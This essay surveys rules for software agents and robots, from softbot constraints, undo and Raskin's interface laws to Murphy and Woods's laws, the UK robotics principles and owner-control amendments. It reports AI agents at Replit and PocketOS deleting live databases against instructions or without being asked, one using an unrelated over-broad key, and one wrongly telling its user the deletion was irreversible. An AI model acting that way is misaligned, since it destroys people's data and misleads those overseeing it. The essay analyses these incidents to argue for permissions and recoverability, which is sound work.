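The harder problem is writing the constraints in advance. The tape constraint has gaps, because the softbot could empty the thesis file to zero bytes, which would free all 60 megabytes and leave a file of that name on the disk. The constraint also accepts a tape copy made before the student wrote the last three chapters. Each gap needs another constraint, and the user has to anticipate the gap before the softbot exploits it.

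Weld and Etzioni left open whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm. They assumed that the agent knows the state of the world completely and correctly, that nobody else changes anything while it works, and that every action has exactly the effects listed for it. They also said little about waste. An agent making an omelette has to break some eggs, and they suggested a further constraint to keep the number down, but satisfying it might again require searching through every plan.

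They were doubtful about forbidding harm through inaction. They noted that computers already gave people primitive protection from their own mistakes by asking, for example, whether a user really wants to delete all her files. They expected people to find more of this extremely annoying, and they worried that an agent with a general duty to prevent harm might spend all its time looking for danger instead of doing useful work.

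### Raskin's two laws

Jef Raskin thought such messages were a mistake altogether. He had started the Macintosh project at Apple, left when Steve Jobs took it in another direction, and designed a computer for writing called the Canon Cat. His book *The Humane Interface* (2000) borrows from Asimov to set out two laws of interface design, which Reproof's *The Canon Cat and the Mac that Steve Jobs killed* quotes:

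1. A computer "shall not harm your work", and it must not, "through inaction, allow your work to come to harm".
2. It "shall not waste your time or require you to do more work" than it strictly must.

Although the computer is their grammatical subject, these rules are addressed to software designers. That makes the inaction clause much easier to follow. A care robot that tries to obey Asimov's version has to predict falls and judge whether its owner is competent. A word processor mostly allows harm through inaction by failing to save, and a designer can deal with that once, for every user, without the machine having to judge anything.

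Raskin pressed the save key after every paragraph or few sentences and copied his work to a floppy disk every couple of hours. He believed nobody should have to do this, because a system "should treat all user input as sacred". His ideal computer saved continuously and kept the characters a person typed while the screen was waking up. It also recorded every command, so the user could undo and redo anything, including the deletion of a file. Because of the second law, he also wanted the computer to start without making the user wait and to reopen a document where the user had stopped.

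Programmers have since built systems on the first law. A contributor to *Jef Raskin's cul-de-sac & the quest for the humane computer* describes CoreObject, a storage system for a desktop project called Étoilé, which saved every change automatically and let the user return to an earlier state without destroying the later ones. Garfinkel (2000), in *Undo me!*, points out that a program must remember every change that affects the user's data, and that Microsoft Word did not. Its undo command reversed the last change to the document but not changes to the clipboard, so a person who undid a cut and then pasted could get the wrong text.

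### Why "Are you sure?" fails

Suppose a person deletes 1,000 files a year, 5 of them by mistake, and spends two seconds on a confirmation box each time. The boxes take about 33 minutes of her time a year, which breaks Raskin's second law. They also break the first, because "OK" is the right answer 995 times out of 1,000, so she soon presses it without reading, even when the deletion is a mistake.

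Garfinkel had lost the minutes of a board meeting this way a month before he wrote. An hour into the meeting, a colleague asked him to send her his notes from his handheld computer. He meant to tap "Beam Memo" but tapped "Delete Memo". When a confirmation box appeared, he assumed it was about beaming and pressed OK. The device could undo edits to a memo, but it could not restore a deleted one.

A box that changes each time would be harder to answer by habit, but Raskin objects that it would also draw the user's attention away from her work and annoy her, according to Brown University's notes on *The Humane Interface*. Some programs make people type the name of what they are about to delete, as the game *Guild Wars* does before it deletes a character. List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* reports that this doesn't always work either. With undo, the computer can delete immediately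 without asking for confirmation, and the user loses time only on the five mistakes.

### Replit, July 2025

AI agents now do what Weld and Etzioni's softbot did, but on live business data. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out an agent from the programming service Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that he repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to show him every proposed change first. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

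The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not reverse the deletion. Replit's introductory guide, quoted by the technology site The Stack, already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, including database changes. Lemkin tried a rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back, as the blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts.

A better instruction would probably not have helped, since "change nothing" has none of the gaps that can make a list of constraints fail. A permission limit would have worked, because the agent's command would have failed if it had been unable to write to the live database. Replit's chief executive promised to separate the development and live databases for this reason. Undo saved the data, but only because Lemkin doubted what the agent told him. A system that relies on undo therefore has to show people that it is available, and should not leave an agent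 to tell them.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The second case is better documented because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts that include the deletion command. The customer, PocketOS, sells booking software to car-rental firms. Its founder describes the deletion in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and the host, Railway, replied in Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

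On 24 April an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for a key that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses, but the key gave access to everything in the account. One request removed the live database, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

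The agent had a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through a web request to Railway, so on a literal reading it didn't break that rule. The rule covered only the dangers its writer knew about. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken this rule and others, and had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. Crane draws a sounder conclusion, that such written rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits should be built into the systems an agent acts on.

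A planner that enforced Weld and Etzioni's constraints might have done better, but only with the right facts. A constraint could, for example, require that every volume either still exist or have a copy. Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups inside the volume, and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Under that constraint, a planner with this information would have refused the deletion or made a copy elsewhere first. Without it, the planner would have counted the backups as copies and approved the deletion.

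A narrower key would have been the surest protection, but the two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have had one. Crane says that every key could do anything, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. The narrower keys he lists restrict where the holder can act, down to a single project and environment. A key limited to staging would probably have stopped the agent. A key that could only change web addresses certainly would have, but he lists no key with that limit.

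Recovery took days. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers stood at the counter. Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says the company also keeps disaster backups off site.

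Railway already offered Raskin's remedy to anyone who deleted a volume through its website, where they had 48 hours to undo the deletion. A program that sent the request directly had no such delay. If it had, Crane could have undone the deletion that afternoon. A week after the incident, Railway announced this change in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab describes the general policy as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

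Crane also asked for confirmation steps, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. Typing the name would add little protection, because an agent can do that as easily as it can send the command. A text message to Crane would have stopped this deletion. But somebody who approves dozens of an agent's requests a day will learn to approve without reading, just as Garfinkel pressed OK.

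Neither case shows how often this happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm by AI agents with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data-security products, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of jobs that agents finished safely.

### Where undo runs out

Both companies got their data back, but others have been less lucky. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). In October a Swedish television series lost its finished season weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats a newspaper's report that an AI agent was responsible, while the broadcaster blames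 "the human factor". The editors still had the raw footage, but they had to cut the season again because the backup system had also failed. A backup protects data only if the agent cannot reach it and someone has tested that it can be restored.

Even a perfect undo has drawbacks. A person who deletes a file of medical records may want it gone now, not in 48 hours. Undo also works only on things the computer controls. It cannot recall an email that somebody has read or restore a tree that a garden robot cut down by mistake. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, wrote in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005) that there are arguments against Raskin's view of confirmations, especially in its extreme form. Actions that cannot be undone are a good argument against it, because a check beforehand is the only protection. Such checks are more likely to work if they are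 rare, so making everything else reversible also gives people a reason to read the few warnings that remain.

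## Rules for the people who deploy robots: Murphy and Woods, and the UK principles

After an agent wiped PocketOS's database, Railway changed its own service so that customers could undo a deletion, instead of writing a better rule for agents. Two sets of rules from around 2010 similarly put the duties on the people who build, sell and use robots. The roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods published three laws in 2009 under the title "Beyond Asimov". A year later, a group convened by two British research councils drafted five principles.

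### Who answers for a robot

Murphy works on rescue robots, which involve both operators and people who need help. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post about how the paper came to be written, she recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was actually avoiding heat, which people give off. She drafted her own laws one Saturday morning and insisted on three to mirror Asimov's, but she agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws for robots would do better to start over.

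Murphy and Woods borrow a distinction from *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong. *Functional morality* assumes that a robot can perceive and reason well enough to make moral decisions itself. *Operational morality* links what a robot does, or fails to do, to the decisions of the people who invented, built, bought and deployed it. If an investigator applied functional morality to the hospital robot that stopped in a corridor at two in the morning with its blood samples, she would ask what the robot should have decided. Under operational morality, she would ask who bought a robot with no alarm and why nobody on the night shift was responsible for noticing a late delivery.

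Murphy and Woods criticized each of Asimov's laws, which assume functional morality. They objected to the First Law mainly because it makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for the harm it does. After an accident, people look for whoever gave the machine the wrong instructions or failed to stop it, ask that person for an explanation, and judge whether the explanation is good enough. A robot cannot take part in that exchange. Murphy and Woods also thought armed robots had already made the law outdated.

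Murphy and Woods said the Second Law relies on robots understanding spoken orders, but people also direct one another by gesture, posture and tone, and experienced teams use codes that outsiders can't follow. They did see a better idea implicit in the law, that a robot should notice the people around it and let them see what it is doing.

Murphy and Woods thought designers applied the Third Law too little. A cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner could detect stairs, while many far more expensive robots had no comparable protection. Bomb-disposal robots left every decision to a remote operator, who might be tired and saw the scene late, through a poor display. They compared this to an astronaut who must ask mission control for permission to duck. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to build "guarded motion", in which a person drives but the software blocks a collision unless the driver explicitly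 orders it. But the extra sensors cost money, and customers tended to be far too confident that nothing would go wrong.

Some of this case was technical and is now out of date. In 2009 commercial software still had trouble recognising the face of a person standing still, and open-ended conversation was beyond any machine. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes an AI model that supervises a robot by sight and gives it instructions in words. Such models still misread scenes, and this one apparently instructed the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. The legal argument doesn't depend on these technical limits. Even if a robot recognised every person and understood every order, someone it injured would still have to claim against its owner or maker.

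### The three laws of responsible robotics

Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) gives the replacement laws, here slightly shortened:

1. A human "may not deploy a robot" unless the human–robot work system meets "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics".
2. Robots must "respond to humans as appropriate for their roles".
3. Every robot must have "sufficient situated autonomy to protect its own existence", provided that this protection allows a "smooth transfer of control" and does not conflict with the other two laws.

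Murphy and Woods's first law covers the robot together with the people and procedures around it. They cited makers of surgical robots as a good example, because these makers test how well a machine senses the pressure of a scalpel and analyse in advance how each part might fail. Builders of mobile robots had a worse record. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the permits it needed, and had to stop in Kansas. Murphy and Woods wrote that some research groups had come to prefer asking forgiveness to asking permission.

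Much of what the first law requires is preparation for trouble. People who deploy a robot can predict that its radio link will drop out somewhere, even if they can't predict where. Murphy and Woods therefore wanted robots to return home when they lose the signal and to stop when they lose satellite positioning, and complained that neither behaviour came as standard. A robot that loses both at once may not know the way home, so a contingency plan has to cover combinations of faults as well as single ones. Murphy and Woods also asked for a written safety plan and checklists, which could be short, and suggested that developers consider what a group of experts would say about their professionalism in a report on their robot after an accident.

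They also wanted every robot to carry a recorder, like the black box in an aircraft. The nurse who finds the hospital robot stopped at six cannot tell whether a motor overheated, a wheel jammed or the software froze. A log of motor temperatures, wheel currents and the last signal from the planning software would show which had happened, provided the recorder ran separately and did not freeze too. The hospital also needed a plan for somebody's phone to ring when the robot had not moved for five minutes, because the recorder alone would not have got the samples to the laboratory.

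The second law replaces obedience with a response that depends on who is speaking. A robot might ignore a hacker, answer an order beyond the speaker's authority with "please have your superior confirm your request", or warn a passer-by that interfering with a police robot may be an offence. The law also covers people who give no orders. A robot that meets a visitor in a hospital corridor could say "excuse me" or dip its camera, rather than only avoiding a collision. Clarke's extended set ranked robots but not the people who command them, and this law fills that gap. A rule that only the owner may give commands is the simplest version of the same idea. Murphy and Woods didn't explain how a robot finds out who somebody is, and it would respond to a thief in a nurse's uniform as it would to a nurse.

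Woods called the third law the most complex of the three. In his example, a robot should not drive off a ledge by accident, but a person may have a reason to send it over, so the robot needs both a reflex that stops it and a way for the right person to take control. Control can also pass from the person to the machine. Some aircraft have software that overrides a pilot whose commands would take the plane outside safe limits, because there is no time to discuss it. Murphy and Woods wanted designers to work out beforehand which situations call for a transfer, and in which direction. They found it ironic that robots need to be better at coordinating with people as they become able to do more alone.

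This law would have let Speedy back away from the gas, as he did, but would then have required him to give the problem back to the two men. Radio was useless beyond two miles, so he would have had to return within range.

IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that these laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot can make moral decisions. This is partly right. Under the second law, the robot has to judge what role a person has and how to respond to it, and a designer can settle only some of those cases in advance. But the first law binds people, and the third is an instruction to designers, since a robot can't endow itself with autonomy.

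### From fault to takeover

Murphy and Woods don't give a time limit for a "smooth" transfer of control. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) measured how long one took with a robot arm built to tighten the bolts on pipe clamps in places too hazardous for people. In 20 trials, the researchers simulated a broken bolt driver, and an operator finished the job by remote control, using a stylus that transmitted the forces on the arm. The operator needed between 3 and 10 seconds to stop the arm and gain effective control of it. The same trained and experienced operator did all 20 trials, so a tired beginner would probably need longer.

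Taking the controls is only one stage of a handover. A tracked robot might get stuck in a tunnel while its operator is doing something else. Ten seconds is a reasonable estimate for detecting the fault, because Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, counted a robot as needing help after 10 seconds without progress. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median network delay of 0.25 seconds each way between the company's driverless cars and its assistants abroad. This example also assumes that the operator needs 8 seconds to understand the situation, which is an invented figure.

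| Stage | What happens | Time taken | Time since the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software registers no progress, stops the motors and saves a log | 10 s | 10 s |
| Alert | The alarm reaches the operator | 0.25 s | 10.25 s |
| Assessment | The operator looks at the camera picture and the map | 8 s | 18.25 s |
| Takeover | The operator gains control | 3–10 s | 21.25–28.25 s |
| Response | The first command reaches the robot | 0.25 s | 21.5–28.5 s |

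These figures come from different machines, so the total is an illustration and not a forecast. Detection and assessment take 18 seconds, while doubling the network's speed would save a quarter of a second. Detecting the fault after 2 seconds instead of 10 would save 8 seconds, but the robot would then call for help whenever it paused on a slope.

People also differ over when to step in. Jiang and colleagues showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and let each person intervene once per tunnel. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually because the robot had stalled or was close to a wall. More experienced people waited until the robot was closer to actually failing, which gave it time to free itself. Only five of the 27 counted as experienced, so the result is tentative. Still, if a robot doesn't signal its own faults, how soon someone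 notices them depends on who is watching.

Half a minute may not matter for a robot that is standing still. But suppose it is rolling towards a ledge at 1 metre per second and detects the ledge immediately. The remaining stages take 11.5 to 18.5 seconds, so if it keeps rolling while it waits for a person, it travels 11.5 to 18.5 metres. If it brakes by itself within half a second, it stops in half a metre. No remote operator can react that fast, however skilled, which is why the third law requires some autonomy before it requires a handover.

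The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described the same order of events for driverless vehicles. The vehicle notifies a remote operator as it starts a manoeuvre to reach a state of minimal risk, usually a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the scene and takes over once the vehicle is safe. The operator later hands control back but keeps watching for a while in case something goes wrong.

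A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Drivers in partly automated cars, who are already at the wheel, take over in 2.72 seconds on average, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of many experiments. The averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. But *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) warns that fast responses can come with abrupt braking, swerving and smaller safety margins. Pagliara and colleagues' operator tightened the bolt in 19 of the 20 trials. In the other trial, the arm collided with itself and the operator didn't realise, although the screen showed the arm's full posture.

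AI supervisors also have trouble with takeovers. *Body and Soul* examines one set of 25 takeovers, of which 9 led to a recovery, 14 left the step unfinished and 2 were unclear. The supervisor also spoiled some tasks that the robot could do alone. In three of them, it took over, missed its grasp and could not try again because the takeover software kept the gripper closed.

### Remote help for driverless cars

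Driverless taxis now depend on transfers like these every day. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The assistants respond when a car requests help but don't watch the cars, and a car may reject their advice. Detecting when a car needs help therefore depends almost entirely on the car's own systems.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven American companies about such arrangements for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Several said their vehicles often pull over if they lose contact with an assistant, which is close to what Murphy and Woods had found missing in 2009. One-way delays ranged from about 0.1 seconds to a worst case of 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour covers 6.7 metres. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so nobody outside them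 can work out whether 70 assistants are enough.

The companies also gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car, acting on incorrect information from an assistant, had passed a school bus with its stop sign out. In this case, the transfer of control made matters worse. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the taxi and its assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Murphy and Woods's first law sets the same test, because it applies to the whole "work system".

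### The UK principles

In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) held a retreat on robotics, jointly with the Arts and Humanities Research Council, for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that officials feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Nobody had asked the group to produce anything, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. The EPSRC put the resulting principles online in 2011, and they first appeared in a journal as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), *Principles of robotics*.

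The group thought Asimov's laws were wrong in form, because they tell robots how to behave "as if they were people". It addressed its own rules to designers, builders and users, and wrote each one in a semi-legal version and a plainer one. Slightly shortened, the semi-legal versions are:

1. Robots are "multi-use tools". Except where national security calls for it, nobody should design them "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans".
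2. "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." People should design and operate robots to comply with existing laws, rights and freedoms, including privacy, "as far as is practicable".
3. "Robots are products." Their designers should use processes that "assure their safety and security".
4. "Robots are manufactured artefacts." Their "machine nature should be transparent", and their design should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users.
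5. "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed."

Bryson says the first three UK principles correct Asimov's three laws. A robot is not responsible for its actions, so it cannot be guilty of killing, but people can choose not to build it as a weapon. Obedience implies a moral agent, so under the second principle people must keep their machines within the law. A robot also has no self to protect, so the third principle protects people from badly made robots.

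The third principle covers safety and security, which the Three Laws never separated. For safety, the commentary points to measures that already exist for toasters and toys, such as quality marks, national and international standards, and software testing. For security, it says the public knows outsiders can hack computers, and the industry needs ways to show that robots resist such attacks as far as possible. The group also discussed whether a robot might defend itself against thieves, for example with a built-in taser. It deleted a phrase that would have allowed this and concluded that nobody should arm a robot for its own protection.

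Reliability gets less attention. Bryson writes that a robot's manufacturer should answer for the machine "working to specification", just as a car or power tool maker does. This standard is useful if the specification contains a number. A hospital has grounds for complaint if a robot specified to deliver 98 out of 100 samples delivers 60, but it might not if it was simply sold "an autonomous delivery solution". Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, adds that a robot must be fit for its purpose where people actually use it. The robotics advocate Andra Keay later made this explicit in her version of the third principle, published in Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023), which says that robots should be good products, meaning safe, reliable and able to do what their makers claim.

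The fifth principle exists because the other four are of little use to an injured person who can't find anybody to hold responsible. Boden and colleagues note that the British government keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but nobody has to register as the owner of a dog or a cat. They prefer the car model for robots, perhaps only for those that roam outdoors or work in places such as schools and hospitals. An alternative is a searchable online licence for every robot, naming its maker and the person who acquired it. Bryson says that if you find an empty car embedded in your house, you can trace its owner through the number plate, and you should be able to trace a robot's owner too.

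The register gives a person injured by a robot the name of someone to contact first, but it doesn't determine who was at fault. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian because of a design flaw that the owner's modifications made worse, the designer and owner may share liability.

### Legal duties and ethical demands

In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2017) agreed with the general direction of the principles but thought they mixed legal and ethical obligations. He noted that a reader may wonder whether to follow a rule that the law already forces her to follow. His clearest example is the phrase "as far as is practicable" in the second principle. A company can't normally tell a court that it obeyed the law as far as was practicable. The third principle has a different problem, because some robots are not products in the legal sense. Much of product law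 doesn't cover a machine that a laboratory builds and never sells, so the principle requires something the law may not, without making this clear.

Müller also found the fifth principle redundant and too simple. The law already determines who is liable, and often the manufacturer, the seller and the user all are. He proposed that the principles first state what a particular country's law requires, then list any further ethical demands separately.

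Much of the principles' purpose was to restate the law. Bryson says the group wanted to make clear that robots are no different from other manufactured goods and that existing law should be adequate for them. That was worth telling a public that might blame the robot. But a manufacturer needs to know which of the five principles it could be taken to court for breaking, so Müller's complaint still stands on that point. The principles are not legally binding, unlike the machinery rules now enforced under European law.

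In April 2016 a British society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to review the principles. Contributors judged whether the principles were correct about robots and people, covered the important issues, and were usable by developers, users and lawmakers. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that the workshop voted on fourteen proposed changes or comments and adopted nine by majority, although their breakdown shows only seven with more than half the vote. Everyone agreed that the principles needed amending "through a thorough and inclusive process".

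Workshop participants argued hardest over whether robots are merely tools. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, objects that the principles assume we already know the limits of what robots will become. He expects machines that combine the properties of tools with some psychological capacities. Bryson answers that people choose what to build. Since somebody will own every robot, and owning persons is wrong, she thinks manufacturers should not make robots that are persons.

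Despite these faults, the principles had more practical effect than Clarke found for Asimov's laws. Boden and colleagues note that BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, incorporated them in 2016.

The law professor Frank Pasquale also addresses his rules to builders, but he is mostly concerned with how robots affect work and politics. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an extract from his 2020 book, he argues that robots and AI should complement professionals instead of replacing them, should not "counterfeit humanity", should not intensify arms races, and must always indicate who created, controls and owns them. This last rule resembles the fifth UK principle, but it covers several parties, while the UK text has one "person", so it partly meets Müller's objection. Pasquale would also shift responsibility to a hacker who disables a robot's built-in constraints. His rules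 would govern whether a hospital should replace its porters with robots, but they have little bearing on a robot that has stopped in the corridor.

### What the robot does in the meantime

Researchers who want machines to reason about ethics point out that registering who is responsible for a robot doesn't help the robot decide what to do when, for example, it is rolling towards a ledge. An article in Scientific American argues that designers can hardly anticipate every decision a robot will face, and that forbidding every action that might raise an ethical concern would rule out much useful work. It proposes designing robots that can apply ethical principles to new situations themselves.

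The handover figures support the first half of that argument. For 20 seconds or more after a fault, no person can direct the robot, so something else has to determine what it does. Rules for people can't do that until a designer turns them into behaviour. Often the behaviour can be simple, such as stopping at a ledge or pulling over when the link drops, and requires no moral reasoning. The objection is much stronger for a rescue robot that has found two trapped people and lost its signal, because no simple automatic response is adequate and even waiting is a choice.

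Even when a robot has to decide alone, that doesn't make it answerable for the decision. Müller, drawing on earlier work with the philosopher Thomas Simpson, holds that autonomous robots do not take ethical responsibility away from humans. People chose to send out a robot that would decide alone, and people chose how it would decide. This seems right at least in part, because if a company could escape blame by making its robots more autonomous, it would have a reason to do so.

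Deciding which person should be held responsible is harder. Boddington warns that replacing human agency with a robot's may affect how people attribute responsibility, and Murphy and Woods observed that after accidents organisations often blame human error even when the system was running by itself. The remote operator is the easiest person to blame because she was the last to touch the controls. Whether she deserves the blame depends partly on how much time she had to react, which a recorder would show if it logged the times of the fault, the alarm and the takeover.

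## Security rules: who may command a robot and who may reach its communications

A recorder can log when somebody takes over a robot, but the log is of little use unless it also records who that person was and whether they had the right to take over. Asimov's Second Law doesn't require a robot to check either, so a robot lawnmower would have to obey a thief who ordered it into his van. Murphy and Woods's role-based responses work only if the robot has already identified the speaker.

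Two other proposals address this gap directly. In 2006 Greg London wrote seven amendments to the Three Laws that give control of a robot to its owner. In 2017 Bob Gourley and Jane Melia proposed a law against unauthorised access to a robot's communications.

### Two checks before a robot obeys

*Authentication* means checking who is giving an order, for example with a password, a fingerprint or a secret key stored in a phone. *Authorisation* means checking whether that person may give that order. A hospital robot could authenticate a porter by reading his badge and then check his order against a list of what each role may do. The list might allow a porter to send the robot to the laboratory, a nurse to open its sample drawer, and only an engineer to change its software.

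A robot needs to check both who is giving a command and whether that person is allowed to give it. A robot that reads badges but has no list of permissions could let a porter change its software, and one that has the list but doesn't read badges could let a visitor do so by claiming to be the engineer. A missing list is probably easier to overlook, because everyone who uses the robot has logged in properly and the system appears to be working.

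### London's seven amendments

London wrote his amendments in reply to an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier about who controls people's computers. Schneier published them on his blog, Schneier on Security, in *A Robotic Bill of Rights* (2006), and London explained his purpose in the comments. He thought the Three Laws stopped robots from harming people but did not stop people from controlling one another through their robots. His example was the "rootkit", hidden copy-protection software that Sony's music CDs had installed on customers' computers. The First Law would not have forbidden it, because it injured nobody, but it gave Sony some control over other people's machines.

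Slightly shortened, the amendments are:

1. A robot "will act as an agent representing its owner's best interests".
2. It "will not hide the execution of any order from its owner".
3. It will not carry out any order that goes against "its owner's standing orders".
4. Its standing orders "can only be overridden by the robot's owner".
5. The owner can halt its execution of any order.
6. The owner can override any of its standing orders.
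7. It will not carry out anyone else's order without telling the owner what the order is, what effects it would have and who gave it, "and then getting the owner's permission".

The first amendment deals with loyalty and the second with disclosure. The third, fourth and sixth set the priority of standing orders, which stay in force until someone cancels them. The fifth covers halting, and the seventh requires the owner's permission for orders from third parties. All seven add to the Three Laws, so an owner still could not order her robot to injure someone.

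Suppose the owner of a robot lawnmower has given it one standing order, not to mow after 8 p.m. The table shows how the amendments apply to three more orders.

| Amendments | Owner at noon: "Mow the lawn" | Stranger at noon: "Drive into my van" | Owner at nine in the evening: "Mow the lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (1) | Serves her interests | Goes against her interests | Serves her interests, if she is the judge of them |
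| Disclosure (2) | The mower may not hide the job | The mower may not hide the drive | The mower may not hide the job |
| Standing orders (3, 4, 6) | No conflict | No conflict, since the standing order covers only mowing | Forbidden until she overrides the standing order |
| Halting (5) | She can stop it | She can stop it | She can stop it |
| Permission (7) | Not needed | The mower must tell her and ask | Not needed |
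| Result | It mows | It stays unless she agrees | It mows once she has overridden the standing order |

Under the Second Law alone, the mower would obey all three orders. The loyalty and permission amendments both protect the owner from the thief, but permission is more dependable because the mower doesn't have to work out that riding in a van is bad for its owner.

The third amendment forbids any order that goes against a standing order, including one from the owner. She can override the standing order, but London doesn't say whether her evening order to mow is enough to do so. If it is, the standing order won't help her when she has forgotten about the neighbours' baby. If she has to cancel it explicitly, the mower should at least remind her that it exists.

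The permission rule also has problems. One reader of Schneier on Security remarked that a robot would have to be somewhat clairvoyant to describe an order's effects in advance. The robot that served the poisoned milk in Asimov's story could have described only a glass of milk. Another reader expected owners to receive so many warnings that they would ignore them, as people already do with confirmation boxes on computers. A hospital robot that took 60 orders a night from nurses and porters would have to send 60 requests to its owner, an institution with nobody available at night to answer them. London gives owners no way to approve a kind of order in advance or to let somebody else approve it, but an authorisation list would allow both.

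The rule for halting a robot also needs to be wider. A neighbour might see the mower heading for a child's foot and shout at it to stop. Under the seventh amendment, the mower has to ask its owner first because the order comes from a third party. The First Law doesn't stop the mower either, because it hasn't recognised the foot. Anybody standing next to a dangerous machine should be able to press a stop button without authentication. A stop command sent over the internet needs authentication, because otherwise a stranger could halt every mower in a city.

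### When the owner is absent, threatened or dead

The fourth and sixth amendments look like the same rule, and one of Schneier's readers said so. Another, Pat Cahalan, pointed out the difference. For any person and any standing order,

- the fourth amendment requires that if the person can override the order, the person is the owner;
- the sixth requires that if the person is the owner, the person can override the order.

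The fourth and sixth rules are converses of each other. With only the fourth, an owner could order her robot never to open a certain door, however much she begged, and then be unable to cancel the order. The sixth lets her cancel such an order.

The sixth amendment lets the owner cancel any standing order, so she cannot use one to protect herself from her own later decisions. Someone who expects to drink at a party might want the robot to keep her car keys until morning, but she can demand them at midnight. A robber can also threaten the owner with a gun and make her cancel a standing order. Both security checks will succeed, since she is the owner and is allowed to cancel it. A reader who signed as MS raised this problem and asked how much pressure should count, from a gun to the head to a threat of dismissal. Banks use time locks that their own managers cannot open early, but the sixth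 amendment rules out orders of this kind. Delaying a few chosen overrides by an hour would leave the owner in control of almost everything and give a robber less reason to threaten her.

The amendments don't cover the owner's death. After she died, nobody could override her standing orders or approve anyone else's, so her care robot might keep carrying meals to an empty bedroom. MS worried that a clever adversary could convince a robot that it had a new owner, and suggested a total ban on transferring ownership after the robot first starts up. That would hinder thieves, but also prevent anyone from inheriting a robot or buying one second-hand. A register of owners, like the one the UK group suggested for a different purpose, would allow transfers but give thieves a reason to attack it.

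Emergency workers often can't wait for an owner's permission. A firefighter who finds a delivery robot blocking a staircase would have to wait while it tried to reach its owner. One reader assumed that police orders would outrank the owner's. Another replied that the amendments contain no such exception, and that if they did, the police would control everybody's robots. Narrow authorisation could meet both concerns. Any firefighter could tell a robot to move out of the way, but could not make it hand over its camera recordings. The robot would still need to authenticate firefighters, but a mistake would matter less, since an impostor could only make it move.

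London was most concerned about manufacturers. Several readers doubted that buyers would really own their robots, because companies license software instead of selling it. One asked about cars that the maker can switch off remotely at the police's request. London answered that the owner, not the robot or a company, should decide what her interests are. The principle is clear, but a rule inside the robot cannot enforce it, because a manufacturer that can replace the robot's software can also remove the amendments. A rule against hidden control by the manufacturer therefore has to bind the manufacturer itself.

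### A law about communications

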